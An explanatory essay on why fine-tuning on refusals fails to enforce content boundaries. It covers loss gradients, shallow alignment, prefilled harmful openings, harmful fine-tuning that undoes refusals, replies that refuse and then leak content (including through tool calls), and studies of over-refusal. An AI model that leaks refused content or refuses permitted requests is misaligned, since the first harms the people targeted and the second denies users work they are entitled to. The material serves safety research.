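# Why supervised fine-tuning on refusals does not enforce semantic boundaries, and which training targets can change that

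## Supervised fine-tuning, refusals and semantic boundaries

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to reproduce replies that people or other models have written. It follows pre-training, the much longer stage in which the model learns to continue ordinary text. Developers use SFT to turn a text predictor into an assistant and to teach it refusals. They collect requests that the assistant should turn down, pair each one with a written refusal, and train the model on the pairs. Afterwards the model declines most requests of that kind. But developers usually want a semantic boundary, which is a limit on what the assistant conveys, however anyone words the request or the reply. Training on refusals does not by itself impose such a boundary.

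### From tokens to a loss

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the context, meaning everything it has read and written so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The network first computes a score $z_v$ (a "logit") for each token $v$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

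$$p_\theta(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. After the words "The polls close at", a model might give "eight" a probability of 0.6 and "seven" 0.2, and spread the remaining 0.2 over thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the context and runs the model again.

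The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product. *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of small models that solve mathematics problems in Bangla, writes it this way for a request $x$ and a reply $y$:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If a reply has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the reply as a whole has probability 0.36.

An SFT example consists of a request and the reply that the model should learn to give, which is the target. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower a quantity called the loss. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of openly available training data for assistants, gives the loss in a form that later recipes repeat:

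$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j} m_j \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

The sum covers the whole text, including the request. The switch $m_j$ is 1 if token $t_j$ belongs to the target and 0 otherwise, so the loss is the sum of the negative log probabilities of the target tokens. For the three-token reply above, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 ≈ 1.02. A target token with probability one adds nothing, and a target token's contribution grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. Lowering the loss therefore means raising the probabilities of the target tokens. During this training, the context for each token is the written reply up to that point, not what the model would have produced itself.

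*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons for scoring only the assistant's tokens: the model should learn to answer the user's question, not to predict it, and scoring the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. The request still matters because the model predicts every target token with the request in its context.

Recipes differ in which tokens they score. *Pearl-Chat* (2026) describes a small Luganda model whose training scores the marker that ends the text along with the assistant's words. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recipe that leaves both control tokens and the user's instructions unscored. If the end marker is among the unscored tokens, a refusal example raises the probability of the refusal's words but does not directly raise the probability of stopping after them.

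Supervised fine-tuning trains refusals with the same loss as any other reply. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) mixed 20,000 ordinary instruction-reply pairs with 1,000 toxic requests, each paired with a safe reply from another model, and trained on all of it with the same loss. The refusal pairs made up less than 5% of the examples, but they were enough for the two larger models (7 and 8 billion parameters) to withstand more than 90% of toxic prompts and for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to withstand more than 75%.

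### A boundary on requests and a boundary on replies

Take a civics assistant that a public library offers to voters before a local election. It should answer factual questions about the election, and it should decline to write persuasion aimed at a particular group. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, the study from which this example is adapted, put a policy of this kind in set notation. Let $\Omega$ be all requests on the topic, here politics, and let $H$ be the part of $\Omega$ that the assistant should refuse. The ideal behaviour is

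$$T(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (refuse)} & \text{if } x \in H \\ 0 \text{ (answer)} & \text{if } x \in \Omega \setminus H \end{cases}$$

A trained model only approximates this rule, refusing each request with some probability. $T$ takes only the request as input, so this is a request-level boundary.

The policy is close to one in actual use. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave, bars content designed to manipulate the political views of specific people or demographic groups, but allows persuasive political writing for a broad audience. It also treats disallowed content in a reply the same whether it is in plain words, enciphered or in another language, so this rule depends on what the reply conveys. For a boundary at the reply level, let $V(y) = 1$ when a reply $y$ conveys content that the policy disallows, and 0 otherwise. For the civics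 assistant, $V$ is 1 for any reply that contains a message designed to sway a particular group, even if the user never asked for one, and regardless of the sentence that precedes it.

The two levels do not always match. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows two requests to o3, an OpenAI model trained on refusals, for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics. The model fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that was more openly about lighting the material. Any sensible $V$ would treat answers to the two requests alike, since they would contain the same information. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to refusal training's emphasis on "when to refuse rather than what constitutes unsafe output".

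A working refusal policy tends to focus on limiting what the reply can contain, but it also depends partly on the request. Under the Model Spec, the assistant should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but should describe common shoplifting methods to a shopkeeper who wants to prevent it, though OpenAI concedes that someone could misuse the second answer. The newer policy that Yuan and colleagues describe is based mainly on the reply, yet it still calls for a refusal when a user states a clear intent to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

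Refusal data labels requests but not replies. Each row pairs a request with a reply to imitate, and a refusal as the reply implicitly labels the request as belonging to $H$. No row contains a reply marked as a violation. Developers often have such replies but discard them. Yuan and colleagues used a judge model to filter unsafe answers out of their SFT data, and López-Ávila and colleagues kept a generated refusal only if a second model confirmed that it was one. Filtering makes the targets cleaner, but it also means the model is never trained on bad replies labelled as bad.

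OpenAI's Model Spec explains the same boundaries to people through examples that usually include both a compliant and a non-compliant reply, often to a hard request near a decision boundary, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026). Preference training puts a similar contrast into the training data by pairing a chosen reply with a rejected one.

Supervised fine-tuning on refusals leaves a gap because ordinary refusal data contains no wrong replies marked as wrong. Next-token prediction can learn from such examples when the data includes them. *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (2025) keeps wrong replies in the context, excludes their tokens from the loss, and trains the model to write a "No" verification tag after them.

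### Three replies from the civics assistant

Suppose the ballot includes Measure 4, which would raise the local property tax to pay for a new bus line. One user asks when the polls close and what Measure 4 would change. Another asks for a leaflet that plays on pensioners' fear of losing their homes, to turn them against the measure. The factual question lies outside $H$ and the leaflet request lies inside it. Three possible replies:

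| Reply | Declines in words? | Gives disallowed content? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the leaflet request: "I can't write a message aimed at pensioners' fears. I can set out the main arguments about Measure 4 for a general audience." | Yes | No | Clean refusal |
| To the leaflet request: "I can't write a message aimed at pensioners' fears. A leaflet of that kind would read as follows", and then the leaflet | Yes | Yes | Violation |
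| To the factual question: "I'm sorry, but I can't help with political topics." | Yes | No | Needless refusal |

The clean refusal follows a pattern in the Model Spec, where the assistant declines to write a letter exploiting a neighbour's insecurities and offers an untargeted letter instead. The reply in the second row begins with the same sentence, word for word, but the rest is a leaking continuation, meaning text after or inside a refusal that conveys the content the refusal declined to give. When an SFT example makes that shared sentence more likely, that change alone helps the bad reply as much as the good one.

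### Two error rates, and who assigns them

A boundary has two sides, and a model can fail on either. The harmful-response rate is the share of disallowed requests to which the whole reply gives disallowed content. Over-refusal is the share of allowed requests that the model declines. Write $R(y) = 1$ when a reply declines the request, take a test set of requests from $H$ and another set $A$ of allowed ones, and let $y_x$ be the model's reply to $x$:

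$$\text{harmful-response rate} = \frac{1}{|H_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{x \in H_{\text{test}}} V(y_x) \qquad \text{over-refusal} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} R(y_x)$$

Either rate alone is easy to bring to zero, since a civics assistant can avoid all harmful responses by refusing everything, or all over-refusals by answering everything. Training that lowers one rate also tends to raise the other. When Lu and colleagues trained their models on refusals, the models also rejected more than 20% of harmless requests with alarming wording, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts results into four groups, by whether the request was harmful or benign and whether the model refused or answered, and reports one rate for harmful requests and another for benign ones.

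The formulas use two different tests of a reply, $V$ and $R$, and much of the confusion in this area comes from computing one and reporting it as the other. The simplest test checks the reply against a list of phrases. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025) gives a typical list, with entries such as "I can't" and "I must decline", and counts any reply containing a listed phrase as a refusal. A judge that reads only the opening words works in much the same way. Both are rough measures of $R$, but neither measures what the rest of the reply conveys, so both classify the leaflet reply and the clean refusal the same way.

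In a hypothetical test of 100 requests for targeted persuasion, an assistant refuses cleanly 80 times, refuses but then writes the message 15 times, and writes the message straight away 5 times. An evaluator who judges responses by their opening words would count 95 refusals and report a harmful-response rate of 5%, when the true rate is 20%. If a change in training then made the assistant begin those 5 direct answers with a refusal but still write the message, the reported rate would fall to 0% while the true rate stayed at 20%.

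Most recent evaluations therefore have a language model read the whole reply under written instructions. The work that used the phrase list above treats it only as a secondary check, and its main judge marks harmful compliance "even if it includes warnings or apologies". *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) calls this pattern "safety-washed compliance" and counts it as compliance. It also includes ambiguous replies in the denominators of both its error rates but in neither numerator, which lowers both rates slightly. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, has a finer rule for hedged replies. If the assistant says it cannot help and then offers general principles, the reply counts as compliance only if the principles are concrete enough to advance the harmful request.

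*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts a reply as an explicit refusal if the assistant says that it cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked, even if the requested content follows. This definition is reasonable because the study uses a separate model to judge harmfulness. However, the study would label the leaflet reply differently from *SomaliBench Eval*, so the refusal rates in the two studies measure different things. López-Ávila and colleagues also use one model to score refusal and another to score unsafe content, and call the two properties "not interchangeable".

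A long reply that opens with a refusal is not necessarily a leak. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) uses a language model to judge replies that contain refusal wording and at least 200 characters of other text. In one such reply, the assistant declined to write a mocking tweet and offered a respectful one instead, and the judge correctly classified it as a refusal. The clean reply about Measure 4 has the same structure, so a person or a model has to read past the first sentence to tell whether such a reply leaks.

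On allowed requests, a phrase list can make the opposite error. If the assistant says that it can't give tax advice but then explains Measure 4 well, the list would record a needless refusal. *XSTest* (2023), a set of test requests for over-refusal, has a separate category, partial refusal, for replies that mix refusing and answering, and it uses hand labelling because refusals take so many forms.

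A judge model that reads the whole text can still mistake answers for refusals. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) studied what safety training does to models' cultural knowledge. Three people checked 500 replies that its small judge model had labelled refusals, and found that roughly 27% contained a substantive answer. A rule-based screen, which agreed closely with the human labels, then flagged 36.5% of about 219,000 such "refusals" from 26 models as probably not genuine. The study's main effect held after the relabelling, but a refusal rate based on the judge's original labels would have been much too high. A judge model's safety layer can also prevent it from assessing a reply, as happened with 34 of 800 request-and-reply pairs in *SomaliBench Eval*, which a native speaker of Somali then labelled by hand.

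## What the training loss scores and what it leaves unscored

During SFT, a refusal example affects the model only through the gradient of its loss. The gradient gives how fast the loss rises as each trainable parameter increases, and training moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient at a single token is simple enough to work out by hand, and it shows which alternatives to a refusal lose probability.

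### The gradient at one token

Let $y$ be the target token at some position in a reply. With the softmax formula written out, the loss there is

$$\ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

Now raise one logit $z_v$ slightly. The term $-z_y$ changes only if $v$ is the target, and its slope is then $-1$. The slope of the second term is $e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$, which is $p_v$ again. So

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} p_v - 1 & \text{if } v \text{ is the target} \\ p_v & \text{for every other token} \end{cases}$$

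A training step therefore raises the target token's logit in proportion to one minus its predicted probability, and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's predicted probability. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) bases its account of fine-tuning on the same differences between target and predicted probabilities.

Suppose the civics assistant has just written "I can't write a message aimed at pensioners' fears." The written refusal ends there, so the next target is the token that ends the reply. The model currently gives that token a probability of 0.60, "However" 0.30 and everything else 0.10 (treated here as a single token). A step of size 1, applied directly to the logits, has this effect:

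| Next token | Probability before | Gradient | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of reply | 0.60 | −0.40 | +0.40 | 0.741 |
| "However" | 0.30 | +0.30 | −0.30 | 0.184 |
| Everything else | 0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0.075 |

So the example pushes "However" down, although nobody labelled it as wrong. The push weakens as training succeeds. Once the model stops with probability 0.99 and "However" has probability 0.0075, the push on "However" is also 0.0075, forty times weaker than at the start. The model would still continue with "However" in about one reply in 133.

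The size of the push also doesn't depend on what follows "However". The next words might be "I can set out the main arguments for a general audience", which the policy allows, or the leaflet. The step makes both continuations less likely by the same factor because it acts on the word they share.

What the model does after "However" is a separate matter. The probability of reaching the leaflet by this route is a product:

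$$p(\text{“However”} \mid \text{refusal}) \times p(\text{leaflet} \mid \text{refusal, “However”})$$

The example lowers the first factor, the probability that the model reaches "However". Its reply ends before that point, so it has no target that would directly train the second factor, the probability that the model then writes the leaflet. If the second factor stays at 0.5, training can lower the first from 0.3 to 0.0075, which lowers the product from 0.15 to 0.00375. A model that does reach "However" is then as likely as before to write the leaflet, unless training on other contexts has changed that.

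### When the loss skips the end marker

If a recipe leaves the end marker unscored, the loss excludes all the probabilities in the table above. Training then doesn't directly change the probabilities of stopping and of "However", which stay at 0.60 and 0.30.

The example still makes the refusal sentence more likely, so refusals that continue past that sentence also become more common. If the chance that the assistant opens with that sentence rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the share of replies that refuse and then go on with "However" rises from 6% (0.2 × 0.30) to 27% (0.9 × 0.30). Some of those replies would otherwise have been direct answers, so total harm might still fall. A model that learned to end its replies in earlier training would stop with a probability well above 0.60, so the omission would matter little.

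### Why a low loss does not enforce a boundary on content

The general argument has four premises:

1. The loss has one term for each target token, computed in the context that the request and the written reply supply.
2. In such a context, any other token loses probability only because it competes with the target, and the push on it depends on how likely it is, whatever it means.
3. In all other contexts the loss has no terms, so the model's behaviour there depends on generalisation, meaning how changes to shared parameters carry over.
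4. A semantic boundary applies to every reply that the model might give, including replies that depart from the written refusal, and it sorts them by what they convey.

A low loss on refusals therefore cannot guarantee the boundary. Two models can assign identical probabilities to every target token in the refusal data, even if one always writes the leaflet after "However" and the other never does. Their losses are equal, so the objective does not favour the safer model.

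Researchers call this reliance on written contexts teacher forcing. *RLSR* (2025), which compares SFT with a form of reinforcement learning for instruction following, warns that teacher forcing limits generalisation and that unsafe replies may persist after SFT. *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models* (2025) describes SFT as having "one-sided optimization power". Its example is two answers that differ only in their last token, which is "9" in the good answer and "11" in the bad one. SFT raises the probability of "9", but "11" may remain likely. The gradient does push "11" down at that point, as it did "However", so the complaint is that the push may be too small.

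*Preference learning made easy* (2025) measures a model by its win rate, which is how often a judge prefers its replies to a competitor's. The paper shows theoretically that imitating preferred replies is not the same as optimising the win rate. Imitation can raise the win rate more when the initial model's replies differ widely in how often the judge prefers them.

A model can generalise well even though the training loss doesn't guarantee it. The larger models that Lu and colleagues trained, for example, withstood most toxic prompts, including many that they can't have seen in training. That success came from how the models generalised, and the loss would have been just as low if they had generalised badly.

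### The objection from normalisation

The strongest objection to this argument is that probabilities sum to one. If the model assigns a total probability of 0.999 to refusing a request, all other replies, including leaks, must share the remaining 0.001. On this view, enough refusal data penalises every bad reply at once, without anyone having to list them.

The objection can be made precise. Let $D$ be the distribution of written refusals to a request, none of which leaks. Let $Q$ be the model's own distribution over replies, and let $q$ be the total probability that $Q$ gives to leaking ones. The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(D \parallel Q)$ measures how far $Q$ is from $D$ and is zero when they match. Since $D$ puts all its probability on clean refusals and $Q$ puts only $1-q$ on replies that don't leak,

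$$\mathrm{KL}(D \parallel Q) \ge -\log(1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \le 1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}(D \parallel Q)}$$

With unlimited data, the average SFT loss equals this divergence plus a constant that reflects how varied the written refusals are. Lowering the loss therefore lowers the upper bound on how often the model leaks. At a divergence of 0.01, the model leaks in at most 1% of its replies to requests like those in the data.

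This guarantee means that SFT places some penalty on bad replies. It holds for the requests in training, and for new ones from the same source if the model generalises to them, as long as the model writes its reply from the beginning and stays close to the wording of the targets.

In practice, the ceiling is hard for developers to determine, because they see the loss and not the divergence. The probability of the written refusal also limits the total probability of all other replies, but this limit is too loose to help, because any exact long reply has a tiny probability. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, SFT raised the average log probability of the target replies from about −130 to −90, and a log probability of −90 is a probability of roughly $10^{-39}$. Harmless rewordings of the target may well account for nearly all the remaining probability, but developers cannot tell from the loss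 on that target how much they account for.

The ceiling on the leak rate also applies only to the average across requests. An average of 1% could mean that every request leaks once in a hundred replies, or that one request in a hundred leaks every time. There is no ceiling for requests unlike the training data, so a model can learn to refuse to write leaflets aimed at pensioners and still write one aimed at tenants.

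Normalisation gives the least protection once a reply has left the target path. If "However" has a probability of 0.0001 after the refusal, at most 0.01% of replies can leak the leaflet by that route, even if the model writes it every time "However" appears there. This bound limits how often the model reaches that context, but not what it writes afterwards. An unlucky sample, a long conversation or text supplied from outside can put a model in a context that its refusal data never covered. Refusal data seldom covers such contexts because people do not naturally write replies that start to comply and then refuse, as *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) points out.

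Some evidence suggests that explicit penalties matter most on requests unlike the training data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of replies and widens the gap in probability between the chosen and the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference model. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) split the DPO loss into a part that raises the probability of the chosen reply and a part that lowers the probability of the rejected one. On held-out requests similar to the training data, the first part accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final replies, and the second had no clear effect. On unfamiliar requests, the second part did shape the replies, though only later in training. This is roughly what one would expect if normalisation were enough to suppress rejected replies on familiar requests but not on unfamiliar ones.

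### How imitation can make rejected replies more likely

So far the logits have moved as if each context had its own. In a real network, every context uses the same parameters, and a step that raises one reply can raise others with it. Let $y^+$ be the target and $y'$ some other reply to the same request. A small SFT step with learning rate $\eta$ (the step size) changes the log probability of $y'$ by approximately

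$$\Delta \log p_\theta(y' \mid x) \approx \eta \, \big\langle \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y' \mid x),\ \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \big\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. In that case $y'$ becomes more likely, even if the developers would have rejected it. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* that the same inner product causes problems for losses that train on the difference between chosen and rejected replies. When it is large relative to the sizes of the individual gradients, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected replies tend to rise or fall together.

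The simplest reason for gradients to align is that replies share words. The clean refusal and the reply that refuses and then gives the leaflet start with the same sentence. Suppose training raises that sentence's probability from 0.2 to 0.9 while lowering the probability that "However" comes next from 0.30 to 0.184. The probability of a reply that refuses and then continues with "However" rises from 0.06 to 0.166. With the first sentence at 0.9, it falls below 0.06 only when the probability of "However" drops below 0.067. A leaking reply can therefore become more likely early in training and less likely later, even when every term of the loss works as designed.

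Ren and Sutherland observed that pattern in practice. They trained small models, from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on the preferred replies from two preference datasets. Every 25 updates, they measured the log probabilities of many other replies to 500 of the training requests. The log probabilities of the preferred replies rose throughout. Those of the rejected replies and of rewordings of the preferred replies rose slightly at first and then declined, although the models never trained on either. Those of preferred replies with their words shuffled fell from the start.

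The paper explains this by two opposing effects. Training on a target reply raises the probability of replies that the network represents as similar, while the constraint that probabilities sum to one lowers the probability of every reply except the target. The first effect weakens as the model becomes more certain of the target, so replies that merely resemble the target eventually become less likely. Replies that were targets for other training requests kept becoming more likely throughout, because they were also trained on directly. The network's measure of similarity also had little to do with meaning. It treated all replies written by ChatGPT as very similar, however much their content differed.

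In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained OPT-350M, a model with 350 million parameters, only on the chosen replies in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The log probabilities of the rejected replies rose alongside those of the chosen ones, and some rejected replies became more likely than their chosen counterparts. Hong and colleagues attributed this to a loss that gives "no direct penalty" to tokens other than the target. The loss formula does contain only the target's probability, but its gradient pushes every competing logit down. A better explanation is that updates to shared parameters raised the probabilities of the rejected replies more than this effect lowered them. These results are consistent with Ren and Sutherland's if the ORPO experiment captured the early phase they saw, though differences between the models could also explain why the results differ.

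Both experiments are now dated, and their models were small even for 2024. A rejected reply in these datasets is usually just the one that an annotator liked less. Neither experiment tracked replies that refuse and then give the refused content, so they show that imitation can make unwanted replies more likely, but not how often refusal training makes such leaks more likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extended the same framework from SFT and DPO to reinforcement learning.

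Lu and colleagues ran the most direct later test on refusals, which compared requests rather than replies. They tracked the total probability of a fixed set of refusals while training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. That probability rose for a toxic request, as intended, but in the early and middle phases of training it also reached about 10% for an ordinary request to describe how a hurricane forms. They also compared the gradients for toxic requests with those for harmless requests with alarming wording, using only the first token of the reply. The gradients were very similar, and the similarity barely changed during training, so SFT was not teaching the model to tell the two kinds of request apart. This spillover made the model refuse too much, but it came from the same shared parameters that can make a leak more likely.

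### Whether training concentrates on early tokens

Refusal training seems to change the start of a reply far more than the rest. Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the token predictions of aligned chat models and their base models (pre-trained only) on disallowed answers. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. They also found that a base model needs little training to continue a refusal. When a reply began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the harmful-response rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the base Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the base Gemma-7B. Some shorter openings left rates of around 15%.

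*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) claims that gradients concentrate on early tokens in all autoregressive training, whether by SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model writes replies and training favours those that score well. The paper argues that early tokens receive stronger signals because they have shorter chains of dependency behind them and influence everything that follows.

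The gradient derived above does not support this as a general law. At the logits, the size of the push depends on the probabilities at a position, not on where that position falls in the reply. A target with probability 0.05 gets a push of 0.95, and one with probability 0.98 gets a push of 0.02. During SFT, the network also computes the loss at all positions in parallel from the written text, so the error signal from the fiftieth token passes through no more layers than the signal from the first. The influence of early tokens on later predictions does not by itself weaken the training of the later ones.

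The paper's measurements don't settle the matter either. The paper defines the gradient's magnitude at each position but instead reports KL divergence and counts of "base-favoured" tokens, which the base model finds more likely than the aligned model does. Bach and colleagues read these tokens as signs of incomplete safety training, but successful training produces them too, because each model's probabilities sum to one and an aligned model that has learned to favour refusal words must give less probability to other tokens. The counts were higher at the start of replies (45 for harmful contexts and 30 for benign ones) than later (35 and 25), the opposite of what one would expect if the model had learned less at later positions. The most frequent base-favoured token was an end-of-text marker, and the next most frequent were mostly punctuation and line breaks. The analysis also compared a Llama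 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so part of the difference may come from the change of release.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes a more careful argument, limited to SFT and DPO. It assumes that after some position the base model gives each next token of the reply a probability above $1-\epsilon$, whether the reply is a refusal or a harmful answer. The gradient of the predicted probabilities at those positions is then at most $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ bounds how strongly the parameters affect the logits. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the bound is about $0.14\,C$. Training would therefore mainly change the predictions for the first few tokens of a refusal and leave later predictions close to the base model's. The proof also requires a learning rate that shrinks as the number of steps grows, so the result applies only to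 training with small updates.

Measurements by Lyu and colleagues support a weaker version of the assumption. They tested two base Llama models on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and both models became much more confident after the opening tokens. However, they treat exact-token probabilities of around 0.5 as high enough for open-ended text. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the bound equals $C$, which is no reduction. An average near 0.5 can include many near-certain tokens and a few open choices, so late gradients may still be small at most positions. The claim is plausible for stock refusals, whose endings are predictable, but weaker for refusals that explain something specific.

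The KL pattern in disallowed answers also has a simpler cause. Plain refusal data contains no targets in those contexts, so SFT has no gradients at later tokens there to begin with. For RLHF, Qi and colleagues suggest that a model that almost always opens with a refusal rarely samples a disallowed opening, so it is rarely penalised for what comes next. DPO differs because a rejected reply with disallowed content does supply training terms deep inside that content. The three methods can therefore all change mostly the first few tokens through different mechanisms.

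The only direct measurement of gradient size in this group of studies also suggests that gradients depend more on how unexpected a token is than on its position. Qi and colleagues trained a chat model on answers it would normally refuse to give. The gradients were largest at the first few tokens, where the loss was also highest and the model was most likely to refuse.

Later experiments show that training can change more than the start of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how far training lowered the log probability of each token in unsafe replies. At positions 20 to 100, standard DPO lowered it by an average of 3.3, which makes a token about 27 times less likely, and a version of DPO that presents its data in stages lowered it by 9.0. Both versions train an autoregressive model with a loss summed over tokens, so that kind of loss does not prevent learning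 late in a reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained models to write an assessment of a request before deciding whether to refuse it. The difference between the trained and untrained models then spread across the assessment, peaked near the token that stated the decision, and faded after it.

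## Refusals that turn into disallowed content

A reply can open with a well-formed refusal and still break the policy. The table shows four ways this can happen when someone asks the civics assistant for the leaflet that plays on pensioners' fears about Measure 4.

| Where the content appears | Example | What an evaluator has to read |
|---|---|---|
| After the refusal | The assistant declines, adds "A leaflet of that kind would read as follows", and writes the leaflet. | The whole reply |
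| Inside the explanation | "I can't tell pensioners that Measure 4 will take the home they spent forty years paying for, because that would exploit their fears." | The reasons for refusing |
| In a later turn | The assistant declines, the user asks again, and the assistant writes the leaflet. | The whole conversation |
| Outside the message | The assistant declines but also calls a mailing tool that sends the leaflet to every voter over 65. Or it drafts the full leaflet in its reasoning and then declines. | Tool calls and reasoning |

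Disallowed content after a refusal or inside its explanation is a leaking continuation, and a judge can find it by reading the whole reply. The explanation is harder to judge because an assistant can hardly give reasons without mentioning what it is refusing, and a refusal that rebuts the leaflet's claims has to state them in some form. A reasonable test is whether the explanation gives the user something they didn't already have. The user's request already mentioned the fear of losing a home, so repeating that gives them nothing new, but the sentence in the table gives them a usable slogan.

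A later turn gives the model a new context, which contains its own refusal and the user's next message. If the refusal data consists of single requests and replies, the training loss has no terms in that context. An evaluator can extend the test $V$ to a conversation with replies $y_1, \dots, y_k$ by taking the worst one:

$$V(y_1, \dots, y_k) = \max_i V(y_i)$$

This still misses a leaflet spread across several replies that are each harmless alone, so a judge should also read the replies together. Complying after a refusal isn't always a failure, though. If the user drops the targeting and asks for a leaflet for all voters, the policy allows it.

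A small leak rate also matters more in long conversations. If each reply leaked independently with probability 2%, the chance of at least one leak in 20 replies would be $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. Real replies aren't independent, since each refusal becomes part of the context for the next reply. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office tested four widely used chatbots. According to its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, the tests triggered safeguards such as denials in every case, but all four chatbots still produced information that could help someone plan an attack.

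### How well the opening predicts the ending

One objection is that leaks should be rare in ordinary use, because a reply that opens with a refusal normally ends safely. Diagnostic tests by Qi and colleagues support this. Across 330 harmful instructions, even the untuned Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies only 2.1% of the time after "I apologize, but I cannot", compared with 14.4% after "I apologize" alone. In ordinary text, almost anything can follow an apology, but "I cannot" usually leads to a non-answer.

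The aligned chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B produced no harmful replies after any of the five refusal openings that Qi and colleagues tried. This result measures leaks in undamaged models, and it supports the objection. Zero harmful replies out of 330 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9% on similar requests. The test also covered only direct requests and text replies from two small models that are now old.

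Qi and colleagues attribute the result to pretraining, because in ordinary language people who say they can't do something usually don't go on to do it. Training therefore mainly has to change the opening. Suppose that, after the leaflet request, a base model gives the first token of the written refusal a probability of 0.01 and each of the next 30 tokens a probability of 0.95. The first token contributes 4.61 to the loss and the other 30 together contribute 1.54, so training can remove three-quarters of the loss by changing one prediction.

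Refusals written by people usually refuse from the first word and seldom start to comply before refusing, so they give the model little reason to learn to refuse partway through a response. Recovery examples are a later attempt to fill this gap. The trained models' refusals were also highly uniform. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the test instructions, and the tuned Gemma model opened with "I am unable" on 96.7%.

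Alignment had changed mostly the first few tokens of a reply, so when a reply already began with part of a harmful answer, the aligned models' harmful-response rate rose from near zero to more than 50%.

The objection is therefore right about ordinary chat models that answer direct requests. But the link between a refusal opening and a safe ending comes largely from pretraining. Refusal training can reach a low loss without strengthening that link, and later training can weaken it.

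Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, found an extreme case of refusals turning into harmful content. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding model, on 300 harmful instructions paired with compliant replies. They then gave it 110 harmful requests and grouped these by the model's initial probability of refusing. Harmful content was the outcome for 9 of the 10 requests with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6, 52 of the 68 between 0.6 and 0.9, and 22 of the 32 above 0.9.

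The model produced harmful content for 83 of the 110 requests (75%), even though it had a substantial initial probability of refusing each one. This share falls as the refusal probability rises, but the groups are too small to show whether the decline is real. For the 32 requests in the group with the highest refusal probability, the 95% confidence interval for this share is about 51% to 82%.

Untuned Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B produced disallowed content after 1–2% of full refusal openings, so this fine-tuned model did far worse than models with no safety training. The comparison is loose because the models and requests differ, but it suggests that the harmful fine-tuning broke the link between opening with a refusal and withholding the content. In terms of the earlier "However" example, the model could still be likely to begin with a refusal, while disallowed content after that refusal had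 become much more likely. The fine-tuning targets were compliant replies, so they probably made harmful content more likely in many contexts, including after a refusal, rather than teaching the model to refuse first and then comply.

These figures come from one deliberately damaged model and 110 requests, so they don't measure how often a normally trained assistant leaks. In the study's main evaluation, the judge counted a reply as harmful if it scored 3 or higher on a five-point scale, and level 3 covers engagement without clearly severe harm. If the same threshold applied here, some of the 83 replies may have been fairly mild.

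The refusal opening still mattered for the model that Tian and colleagues studied. In a separate test on 30 requests, they altered the model's internal activations to suppress refusal openings, and the harmful-response rate rose from about 10% to 63%. A refusal opening can therefore contribute to safety without being enough to ensure it, so they designed their training method to supervise the complete refusal.

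### Signals of harm that do not lead to a refusal

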